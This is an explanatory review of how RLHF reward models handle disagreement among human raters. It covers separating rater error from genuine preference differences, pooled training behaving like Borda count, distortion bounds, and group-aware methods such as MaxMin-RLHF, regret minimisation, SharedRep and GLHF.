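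In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) assumes instead that inconsistencies follow a pattern when they come from different preferences but not when they come from errors. Her example has diners choosing from restaurant menus. Frog legs on a menu suggest a skilled chef, so diners who see them choose dishes that are hard to cook, and other diners choose easy ones. Diners also make occasional mistakes. One ranking of the dishes explains 47% of the choices and two rankings explain 93%, but a third adds only about 3%. An analyst who didn't know that frog legs affected the choices could still reasonably conclude that there were two preferences and some noise.

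In general, her method adds another ranking only if it explains enough choices that would otherwise count as errors. She proves that, with enough data, this finds the right number of preferences if people rarely make errors and the preferences lead to different choices often enough. With five preferences, for instance, the error rate must be no higher than about 10%.

This method is much weaker for two-way comparisons, because a ranking and its reverse together explain every possible choice. It can therefore never find more than two preferences, and it decides between one and two by counting the votes against the best single ranking. In the opening example, 22% of votes go against the majority's view. An analyst who expected a 10% error rate would infer two preferences, while one who expected 22% would infer a single preference with more mistakes. With three options, a ranking and its reverse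 can't explain why someone chose the middle one, so those choices give the method more evidence. Liang acknowledges that separating error from differences in preference is sometimes impossible "even conceptually".

### Looking for minority views

If the company already knows which group each rater belongs to, it can estimate reliability within groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE, which treats each rater as either knowing the answer or guessing. It gives each item a separate true answer for each group, so minority raters are scored as less reliable only for departing from their own group's view.

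The team simulated 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority, with five labels per item. As the share of items that divided the groups rose, standard methods such as Dawid-Skene and MACE recovered fewer of the minority's true answers, while NUTMEG continued to recover most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A company that used MACE could easily mistake raters who disagreed with the majority for bad raters.

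NUTMEG needs more labels per item when the minority is smaller. Five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's answers when it made up 30% of raters, but NUTMEG needed more than 15 when the minority made up only 10%. Both cases average about 1.5 minority labels per item, or slightly more, so assigning minority raters to items deliberately would be more efficient than collecting more labels at random. With five random labels and a 10% minority, 59% of items get no minority label.

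NUTMEG doesn't settle whether a dissenter is wrong or different, because it assumes that everyone in a group shares one answer. It treats a dissenter within a group as MACE treats a dissenter in the whole pool. On real data with demographic groups, it helped models predict politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness ratings. Ivey and colleagues suggest inferring groups from behavior, but they haven't tested this.

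*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tries to find a minority without knowing the groups. The method codes votes as +1 and −1 and calculates the covariance between each pair of raters' votes. It then gives each rater a weight, chosen so that the product of two raters' weights is as close as possible to their covariance. If raters' errors are independent, each rater's weight is proportional to how much better than chance they are, as in the calculation for Ana, Ben and Cleo.

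Whether a minority shows up in the data depends on what raters see. In one experiment, 15 simulated raters compared clips of a simulated hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 steps of the robot's training, the majority's weights were roughly above zero and the minority's below. After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated the groups, because the robot had learned to do both and a clip that was better on one goal was usually better on the other.

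The team repeated the test with 110 majority and 40 minority raters. A standard clustering procedure found two groups at the earlier stage and one at the later stage. When the team combined votes within each of the two groups, the results matched the majority's true preferences every time and the minority's about 99% of the time.

A low weight alone doesn't distinguish a minority rater from a random one. In the opening example, majority and minority raters agree on only half of the comparisons, so their votes are unrelated on average. The method would therefore give minority raters weights of zero, the same as coin-flippers. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the low-weight raters agree with each other, which the method doesn't do. Combining votes within each group could do this, since coin-flippers would have no shared preference to find.

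The inventors of these weights proposed using them to detect "cartels", small groups that try to push the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues use the same signal to find minorities with sincere goals, but a company cannot tell from the votes which of the two it has found. Their method also assumes that most raters share one goal and requires every rater to judge every pair, a requirement that none of the five public datasets meets.

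### Consistent raters are not always sincere

Repeats have two serious weaknesses. One is that raters may remember their earlier answers. Suppose there are no camps, and every rater has a 66% chance of choosing the more popular response. Two raters then disagree 44.9% of the time, and a rater who answers twice should disagree with themselves equally often. But if raters copy their earlier answer from memory on half of the repeats, they disagree with themselves only 22.4% of the time. The formula then gives a τ of 0.45, close to the 0.54 in the example with two real camps.

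A company can make copying less likely by waiting longer before repeating a task, swapping the order of the responses, or mixing repeats with many other tasks. But if it waits too long, people may change their minds, and their disagreement will look less persistent than it was.

The other weakness is that repeats measure consistency, not honesty or understanding. A saboteur who reverses their answers on half of the topics would have the same 50% accuracy and 82% self-agreement as the minority raters in the opening example. A rater who always misreads the instructions the same way would also look consistent. Saravanan and colleagues say that stable disagreement need not reflect a real difference in values.

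Asking raters to explain their answers and review them later provides more evidence. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it.

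According to the fitted models, a typical rater disagreed with the consensus on about 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. The rater later rejected their own answer on about 8% of clear items and 6% of ambiguous ones. So people usually stood by their dissent on ambiguous items, which suggests that most of it wasn't careless.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous, so part of the jump from 6% to 35% comes from how they selected the items. Raters may also have found their own explanations persuasive, or accepted several answers to the same question as reasonable. Four people are too few to show how raters in general behave.

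Chew and colleagues also propose a test for shared interpretations. In their model, whether one person accepts another's answer depends on the item, the answer's author, the judge and the pairing of author and judge. If the item matters most, raters probably share one standard and find some items hard. If certain people keep accepting each other's reasoning, they probably interpret the task in the same way. A saboteur could still pass the test by writing plausible explanations, which is easy with a chatbot.

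### What the labels are for

Even when a company knows that a rater is careful, sincere and consistently at odds with the majority, whether it should count the rater's dissent as error depends on why it collected the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters. Under "extension", they apply the designers' standards to more cases than the designers have time for. Under "evidence", they provide information about something independent of the designers, either a matter of fact or what the public prefers. Under "authority", they help decide how the chatbot should behave because they represent the people it will affect.

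| Role | Whom to choose | Meaning of sincere dissent | Does disagreement suggest low quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | An error | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Probably an error by someone | Yes |
| Evidence about public preferences | A representative sample | Part of what the company wants to measure | No |
| Authority | A random or representative group | A legitimate vote | No |

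Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff for hiring raters. If the researchers had held the majority view in the opening example, careful minority raters would have matched them only half the time and missed the cutoff. That outcome would be right under extension, because the raters' job is to reproduce the designers' judgments, but it would be a serious mistake if OpenAI wanted to learn what the public prefers.

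Coyne thinks Anthropic's 2022 project fits the evidence role better. The company left the definitions to its workers and didn't filter workers by agreement, although it banned a few for very poor work. His example of the authority role is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each rater separately and lets a developer choose which groups should decide, and in what proportions.

The roles also call for different ways of combining votes. A majority label is usually fine under extension, and often for facts. But if the company wants to know what share of the public prefers a response, and the answer is 66%, a majority label discards that figure. Under authority, the question is how to combine votes fairly. Majority rule is a natural starting point, but a company may have reasons to give a minority extra weight.

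A company can't consistently claim that its raters represent the public while removing those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that doing both could let a company shift responsibility for a chatbot's behavior onto raters who had little say in it.

Vague instructions cause a related problem. If a company asks which response is more harmless without saying by whose standard, one rater may apply company policy, another their own values and a third their guess about public opinion. All three would answer consistently, so repeating the question would show persistent disagreement even if their values were identical. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

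He recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing a role for each one. For example, a company could ask experts whether a medical answer is accurate, ask trained staff whether it follows company policy, and ask a representative sample whether they like its tone. Dissent would count as a likely error on the first two questions but not on the third. A single vote for the better response mixes all three questions, so even a perfect measurement of persistent disagreement wouldn't show whether it comes from error or from a difference in preference.

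## What is lost when all raters are pooled into one model?

The standard practice is to fit one pooled model, regardless of why raters disagree. If raters only make random mistakes, this works well because the mistakes average out. But if they want different things, the pooled scores are a compromise between their preferences, determined by the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Training as an election

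Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled model ranks responses by Borda count, or average win rate. This ranking can differ from the one we might have hoped for, which orders responses by how much raters value them on average.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the theorem. If a response wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit. At the best-fitting scores, therefore, every response y satisfies

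average over responses z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of votes that y wins against z

The left side is the same increasing function of the score r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929 in a paper on tournament results.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely chosen score for each response. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, which can make its rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score response A below response B even when every rater prefers A, because other comparisons have more effect on the shared parameters.

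Borda count also differs from majority rule. In the earlier example of misreported preferences, B came first with an average win rate of 70%, although A beat each rival 60% of the time. Two of the five raters had lied, but the result would be the same if they sincerely ranked the responses B, C, A, even if A were worth ten points to each of the other three raters and every other response were worth at most one point to anyone. The pooled model can therefore rank another response above the one that most raters prefer and that has the highest average benefit.

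Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the voting rule. The model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. That would put A first here, but it also treats a 51% majority as a clear win.

### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

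Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes. Including the information lowers the benefit by one point for each of them and raises it by ten points for each low-income student. The average benefit rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the response that includes the information gets only 20% of the votes. It would still get 20% if the information were worth 100 points to low-income students, because a vote records which response someone prefers but not by how much.

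This example assumes that people never choose the response they like less. If they sometimes do, their mistakes reveal a little about how strongly they feel, since people with weak preferences make more of them. In an example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of raters prefer response A by one point and so choose it 73% of the time. The other 30% prefer B by M points. A's share of the votes is

0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × σ(−M)

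This never falls below 51%, however large M is, although B has the higher average benefit once M exceeds 2.3.

The same paper derives how much influence each rater has when the differences between responses follow a bell curve. The pooled model's taste is then a weighted average of the raters' tastes, and raters with more predictable choices get less weight. Their weight shrinks only about as fast as their preferences grow, so their influence levels off instead of disappearing. With a single feature, a rater with a taste of strength 10 has about 1.9 times the influence of a rater with a taste of strength 1. The paper therefore overstates its result when it concludes that training ignores the raters who care most.

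Limiting the influence of strong preferences isn't always a defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging benefit across people also requires assuming that ten points mean the same for one person as for another, which we can't confirm from comparisons. Most people would accept that assumption in the college example, since affording college obviously matters more than a slightly longer answer.

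### Why the choice of other responses matters

A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, so the pooled ranking depends on how the company chose the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of raters.

| Response | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average benefit |
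|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response beats the first in direct comparisons, with 50.2% of the votes. But the first beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats it only 52.0% of the time. The more often the third response appears in the data, the more the data favor the first over the second.

When the first two responses are equally common, the pooled model ranks the second response first if the third makes up 2% of the data, but ranks the first response first if the third makes up 4%. The switch happens at about 3.7%, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change it. The ranking also depends on the raters' sharpness. When all three responses are equally common, the first response wins, but the second would win if the raters were half as sharp.

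The example relies on a near tie, so Shirali and colleagues also looked at 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as responses and political groups as types of rater. Changing how often the options are compared could change the pooled ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136 (9%). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between options was enough to change the ranking.

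These figures are only a rough guide to preference datasets, because the team had to infer how much each group valued an option from how many of its members chose it, and because many people were describing themselves rather than judging what a chatbot should say. For example, one question asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and it is unclear what it would mean for "not at all likely" to have the highest average benefit.

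Language models make the problem more common because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Ten paraphrases of the third response would have the same effect as making it ten times as common. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each response less weight when many others resemble it. But someone has to decide how to measure resemblance, and that choice affects the ranking.

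### Why a medium-length summary can win

Borda count favors responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some people love and others dislike. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with three equally large groups who judge summaries of different lengths.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
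| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average benefit | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

When raters compare the medium summary with the short one, the first and third groups prefer medium by one point and choose it 73.1% of the time. The second group prefers short by three points and chooses medium only 4.7% of the time. The medium summary's share of the votes is therefore

(73.1% + 4.7% + 73.1%) / 3 = 50.3%

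The medium summary gets the same share against the long summary, and the short and long summaries tie. The pooled model ranks the medium summary first, although that summary's average benefit is 25% lower than that of either of the other two.

Medium's lead is so small that it would take about 100,000 comparisons between medium and one rival to be reasonably sure that medium was ahead. The lead also disappears if the two strong groups feel even more strongly. If they never chose medium over their favorite, medium's share would drop to 48.7% and it would come last.

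The pooled score for medium is only 0.013 points higher than the others, so gentle training would hardly change a chatbot that started with all three lengths equally common. Its summaries would have an average benefit of about 1.22. Training that pushed hard towards the highest score would make every summary medium and lower the average to 1. If the company took a majority vote among very many raters for each pair, medium's lead would look much larger, since it would win most of those votes.

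Whether medium is the wrong choice depends on the company's goal. A medium summary gives every group one point, while a short or long one gives one group four points and the others nothing. A company that wanted to avoid serving any group badly might choose medium deliberately. But the pooled model would choose it because of a 0.6-point lead in the votes, without anyone deciding that compromise was the goal.

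### Why anonymous votes can't reveal average benefit

No method can tell from the vote share alone which response is better on average, because different averages can produce the same share. Suppose response A gets 52% of the votes against B. This could happen if everyone prefers A by 0.08 points, or if 70% of raters prefer A by one point and 30% prefer B by 3.56 points. A's average lead is 0.08 points in the first case and −0.37 in the second.

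Shirali and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers any number of responses and any smooth rule for how people choose. Multiplying every rater's preferences by 100 and adding 99 indifferent people per rater leaves the average benefit of each response unchanged, but 99% of the population now chooses at random. If A originally led B by one point for everyone, it now gets only about 50.5% of the votes, compared with about 49.5% if B had led by one point.

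As the multiples grow, both shares get arbitrarily close to 50%, so the votes look like coin flips whichever response has the higher average. No fixed number of anonymous comparisons is therefore enough for a method to reliably do better than guessing in every population.

This is a worst case, and few real populations contain one passionate person for every 99 who don't care at all. But anonymous data doesn't show how far a population is from that extreme, so any claim to have found the average depends on an assumption about the raters.

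### What a second vote from each rater adds

The pooled model goes wrong because the average of the logistic function isn't the logistic function of the average. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction for this. If d is the average score difference between two responses and V is the variance of that difference across raters, then

share of votes ≈ σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × V

where σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. DPO uses only the first term. For medium against short summaries, d is −0.33 and V is 3.56. The first term predicts that medium gets 41.7% of the votes, and both terms together predict 48.9%. The true figure is 50.3%, so the correction accounts for most of the gap.

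The team proves that no standard method can estimate V from anonymous votes, but that it can be estimated when each rater provides two votes that the company can link. The company trains a second model to predict how likely the same person is to make both of two given choices. It then applies this model to the same comparison twice to estimate how often a rater would repeat a choice. Comparing that estimate with the overall vote share shows how much raters differ. No rater has to judge the same comparison twice, but the estimate depends on how well the model generalizes from pairs of different comparisons to a repeated one.

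The correction is only approximate. In the summary example, it still leaves medium slightly ahead if training starts from equal scores, because a vote share above 50% still produces a small lead. In a simulation with three types of user, plain DPO favored responses in the middle, while the corrected version favored those with the highest average benefit. Corrections stronger than the theory recommends came even closer to the ideal.

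Shirali and colleagues show that a company can do better if it knows every rater's group. It can collect one vote from each group on every comparison and train only on the unanimous results. All three groups choose medium over short 2.5% of the time and short over medium 6.9% of the time. Short therefore wins 73% of the unanimous votes, which correctly reflects its higher average benefit.

Pooling all raters into one model wastes 91% of the comparisons. With more than three groups, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best average provably must discard every comparison on which the groups disagree. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging their scores avoids this.

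They tested the unanimous method on responses from HH-RLHF, with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous votes agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Pooling lost about four percentage points in both cases. The comparison favors the unanimous method, though, because the team kept drawing votes for each pair until all three types agreed.

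The missing information may be easier to get from other sources. Halpern and colleagues mention the time a rater takes to choose, which can indicate how strong the preference is.

### Distortion: the worst-case loss

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large the loss can be. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average benefit they might have had.

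They measure each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same sharpness β. If people choose their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. When each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 for β = 4.6.

This limit arises when a small minority has a strong preference. Suppose 18.7% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority nearly always votes for the special response, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, so every vote splits evenly and a method can't tell from the votes which response is special. With many responses to choose from, it will almost certainly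 pick one of the others, which have an average benefit of 0.081, less than half of the special response's 0.187. As the majority's benefit shrinks towards zero, with the minority's size adjusted to keep the votes even, the ratio of the special response's average benefit to that of any other approaches 2.34.

The limit is lower when raters make more mistakes. If they chose their least favorite response 10% of the time, the limit would be 1.37. Mistakes are the only sign of how strongly people feel, so a company with perfectly consistent raters would know the least about average benefit.

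Nash learning from human feedback matches the limit. It trains a chatbot, without scoring responses, so that no rival chatbot would win more than half of the votes against it on average. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the chatbot gives each of the three responses some of the time instead of always giving one picked arbitrarily.

| Method | Distortion at β = 4.6, no limit on drift from the original model | Distortion with a limit on drift |
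|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.50 | Can grow exponentially with β |

When drift is limited, the benchmark is the best chatbot within the same limit. RLHF can do very badly here because it may have to choose between two responses that raters rarely compared. Suppose 98% of the responses in the data are of type C, which the original model almost never writes, so the company can realistically train it only to write more responses of type A or type B. A 5% minority gets a benefit of 1 from B and nothing from A or C. The majority gets 1 from C, 0.22 from A and nothing from B.

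With β = 4.6, B beats C 5.9% of the time and A beats C 5.0%. Since nearly all comparisons involve C, the pooled model gives B the higher score, and RLHF trains the chatbot to write B. Yet A has about four times B's average benefit and would beat B in 70% of direct comparisons. The worst case gets exponentially worse as β grows. If the company also chooses which responses to pair instead of pairing them at random, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

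Something like this could happen when a company trains one model on comparisons between another model's responses. Companies also commonly compare responses from the model in training. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can get in that setup, so the exponential result may not apply there.

Nash learning isn't a complete solution either. It doesn't depend on how often each response appears, so in the 2% and 4% example it would choose the second response, which has the highest average benefit. But in the summary example it would always choose medium, because medium narrowly beats both alternatives.

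Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the 2.34 limit also holds for a chatbot that responds differently to different users, if the chatbot's information about users reveals nothing about their tastes. They also measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, compared with 1.08 for a method that accounted for groups. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among chatbot responses, but the result suggests that typical losses are well below the worst case.

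### When pooling is the better choice

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled model ranks responses by average benefit when raters' deviations from the average are random, are independent across responses, and have the same distribution for every response. The college example violates the last condition because the grant information divides people much more than other content does.

*The Sign Estimator* makes the weaker assumption that deviations from the average are symmetric. For everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else must like it less by the same amount. The response with more than half of the votes then always has the higher average benefit. Ordinary training can still get the ranking wrong, because it also fits the size of each majority. The paper therefore changes the loss to count only whether each vote agrees with the order of the scores.

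The researchers tested this with 200 people whom a language model simulated using real survey answers. The ordinary pooled model disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs, and the new method on 8%, even though the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. The new method doesn't need rater identities, so it is easier to use and better for privacy. It can't help in the college example, where the majority prefers the response with the lower average.

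Pooling also makes better use of limited data. In the same simulation, each simulated rater made only five comparisons. A mixture model with two groups did better than ordinary pooling, but models with three or five groups did worse than the two-group model, and none matched the new pooled method. The researchers suggest that using more groups left too little data in each, or that the EM algorithm got stuck.

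When a group has few votes, pooling can estimate its preferences more accurately than using its votes alone. If a group has cast 100 votes, the measured share for one answer has a standard error of about five points. If the group's true share differs from the whole population's by less than that, a precise population estimate will usually be closer to the group's true share than the group's own figure. Data for each group thins out quickly when groups overlap. Brodkey and colleagues point out that K overlapping groups can create up to 2^K combinations, so ten yes/no traits could divide the raters into 1,024 datasets.

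Some rules should also be the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and it is the only option when a chatbot can't tell which group a user belongs to. For example, a company shouldn't train a model to tell users that a useless medicine works, even if some of them like hearing it. Halpern and colleagues add that personalized chatbots may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

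These are good reasons for having one standard, but not for setting it by pooled votes, since a majority could like the false medical claim too. Pooling can even weaken a safety rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, where some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, while one trained on both datasets preferred it 25% of the time. The first model was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary questions, so a company couldn't use it alone, but it could keep the two kinds of judgment separate and decide for itself how much weight to give safety.

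## How much does modeling the groups recover, and who should benefit?

A company that has found groups among its raters can train a reward model for each group. If it still wants a single chatbot, it has to decide how to weigh the groups' scores against each other. It can favor the group that fares worst or maximize an average across groups. If it doesn't need a single chatbot, it can give different users different responses.

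Nearly all the experiments on these options use simulated raters, so they can show whether a method works when distinct groups exist, but not how much real groups lose from pooling.

### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the egalitarian idea that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The method sorts raters into groups by hard clustering and fits a reward model to each group. At every training step, it checks which group's reward model gives the chatbot's current responses the lowest average score, then updates the chatbot to raise that score.

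In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority, 80% of raters, preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. These goals hardly conflict, so the minority could gain with little loss to the majority.

A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. The table shows how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained chatbot's answers over the original model's.

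| Training | Choices predicted, majority | Choices predicted, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal groups | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin, equal groups | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the damage appears as soon as one group is twice the size of the other. At 10 to 1, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip, and training with it made the chatbot worse for the minority.

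Chakraborty and colleagues compare MaxMin with all four pooled versions, but they describe MaxMin's training data as evenly split between the groups, so the fair comparison is with the version pooled from equal groups. Against that version, MaxMin gained 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other. On two more pairs of groups, the gains were between 0.8 and 2.9 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so if GPT-4 judged each prompt once, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points. All six gains are positive, but none is convincing alone.

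### When the minority is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review test with smaller minorities. They found that MaxMin serves both groups about equally well only when the minority is at least about 20%.

The likely reason is a lack of data. MaxMin fits each group's reward model to that group's comparisons alone, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A group that supplies 1% of the data therefore has about ten times the error it would have with the whole dataset. In MultiPref, a 5% minority would be 11 people with about 2,000 judgments between them.

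SharedRep learns a few features of responses from everyone's comparisons and gives each group its own weights on those features, so the minority's data only has to determine a few weights. LoRe has the same structure, but with weights for each individual instead of each group.

The paper's error bound for each group shrinks as the entire dataset grows, which is too optimistic. Only a group's own comparisons provide information about its weights, yet the bound would apply even to a group that had made no comparisons.

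Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on simulated groups with known members. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment. For math problems, both groups gave correctness 20% of the weight. The majority gave the rest to brevity, and the minority to elaborate step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
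|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Training with the true preferences | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Sharing features clearly helps when the minority is 10% or less. On math problems, MaxMin did better when the minority was 15% or 20%. Some of the differences may be noise, since MaxMin did better on math with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, and SharedRep's math scores fell slightly as the minority grew. The main results include only the minority's scores, so they don't show what the majority lost.

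### Lowest reward or largest regret?

Chidambaram and colleagues also want to protect the worst-served group, but they measure how badly each group fares by its regret. A group's regret is the average score it would get from a chatbot trained for it alone, minus the average score it gets from the shared chatbot. Their method minimizes the largest regret among the groups.

The two rules can lead to different choices. In the earlier summary example, long summaries are worth 4 points to one group, and short ones are worth 4 points to another. Medium ones are worth 1 point to everyone, including a third group that values only medium ones.

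Under MaxMin, the chatbot always writes medium summaries, because any other mix gives the last group less than 1 point. But medium summaries give each of the other two groups 3 fewer points than its favorite would. If the chatbot instead writes short summaries half the time and long ones the other half, those two groups each get 2 fewer points than with their favorite, and the last group gets 1 fewer. The maximum regret is therefore 2 points instead of 3, and the average benefit is also higher, at 1.33 points instead of 1.

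Regret suits comparison data better, because comparisons don't determine where a group's scale starts. If we add four points to all of the last group's scores, its predicted choices stay the same. But that group is no longer the worst off, so MaxMin switches to the mix of short and long summaries. The regrets don't change, because the four points cancel out.

Regret also handles random clickers better than MaxMin does. If clustering puts them in their own group, their reward model will give every response about the same score. If that score is the lowest of any group's, MaxMin would keep optimizing for that group without success. A method based on regret would ignore the group, because its regret is close to zero whatever the chatbot writes. Neither rule can distinguish a ring of saboteurs who consistently choose harmful answers from a badly served minority.

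To reduce the largest regret, Chidambaram and colleagues start with the groups that EM-DPO found and give them equal weight. They train one model with DPO, giving more weight to comparisons from raters who probably belong to groups with higher weights. After a few batches, they measure each group's regret, raise the weights of groups with high regret, and train again.

They tested this on their simulated raters from four countries, with 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Mexico's regret was the largest under both methods, though it fell from 3.18 under pooled DPO to 1.73. Britain's fell from 0.78 to zero, and Indonesia and Pakistan had none under either method. Mexico was the second-largest group, so a group doesn't have to be small to lose from pooling.

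The gain was smaller for simulated raters with three personality types. Compared with pooled DPO, the largest group regret fell 17%, from 4.14 to 3.44, while another group's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. The paper describes the regret as almost halved, which is true only in comparison with picking evenly among the separate group models.

These figures also depend on EM-DPO having found the right groups, because the team calculated regret from the learned models rather than the simulated raters' true preferences.

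### What the weighted-average theorem rules out

Suppose a formula combines the groups' scores for a response into one number, and we want it to rank responses the same way for every set of scores that fits the raters' choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the formula must be a weighted average of the groups' scores, possibly with a constant added.

Weighted averages pass this test because adding four points to one group's scores raises every response's average by the same amount. Ranking responses by their lowest group score fails it, as the summary example shows, and so does Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' scores together.

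The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a company can favor a minority and still meet the theorem's condition, as long as it fixes the minority's weight in advance. Shirali and colleagues favor counting everyone equally and say anything else needs a strong justification. They also accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and call this a social choice as well as a technical one.

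This result still allows some egalitarian rules, because it covers only formulas that use the scores of one response at a time. Regret is allowed because it also uses the score of the group's best option. A company could also use MaxMin consistently if it chose a common zero point, such as the average score of the original model's responses. Choosing one would be a judgment about fairness, because nothing in the comparisons supports one zero point over another.

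Averaging scores or comparing regrets across groups still requires a one-point difference in score to mean the same for every group. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a preference from how consistently people choose, so a group of careful raters will have larger score gaps than a group of tired raters with the same tastes. The careful group then has more influence on an average, and its regrets look larger.

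Some methods compromise between these rules. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that maximizes the population's benefit while guaranteeing each protected group a minimum. Another method, by Kim and colleagues, gives groups influence in proportion to their size and limits what they can gain by lying. In the summary example, proportional influence might mean writing summaries of each length a third of the time.

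### A guarantee for each group

All these rules give everyone the same chatbot. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues proposed GLHF, a method that gives users different responses based on groups the company specifies in advance. The groups may overlap, but the company must know who belongs to each one.

GLHF works on one prompt with a fixed list of responses. For each group, it keeps a weight and a probability distribution over the responses. Someone who is both over 60 and a coffee expert gets a blend of those two groups' distributions. When that person compares two responses, GLHF updates both distributions, so it doesn't have to split the data into every combination of groups.

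With enough comparisons, GLHF provably gives the members of each group nearly as much benefit as any fixed mix of responses would, and it does so for all groups at once. When a group's members share a favorite response that GLHF is allowed to serve, they get nearly the greatest benefit possible.

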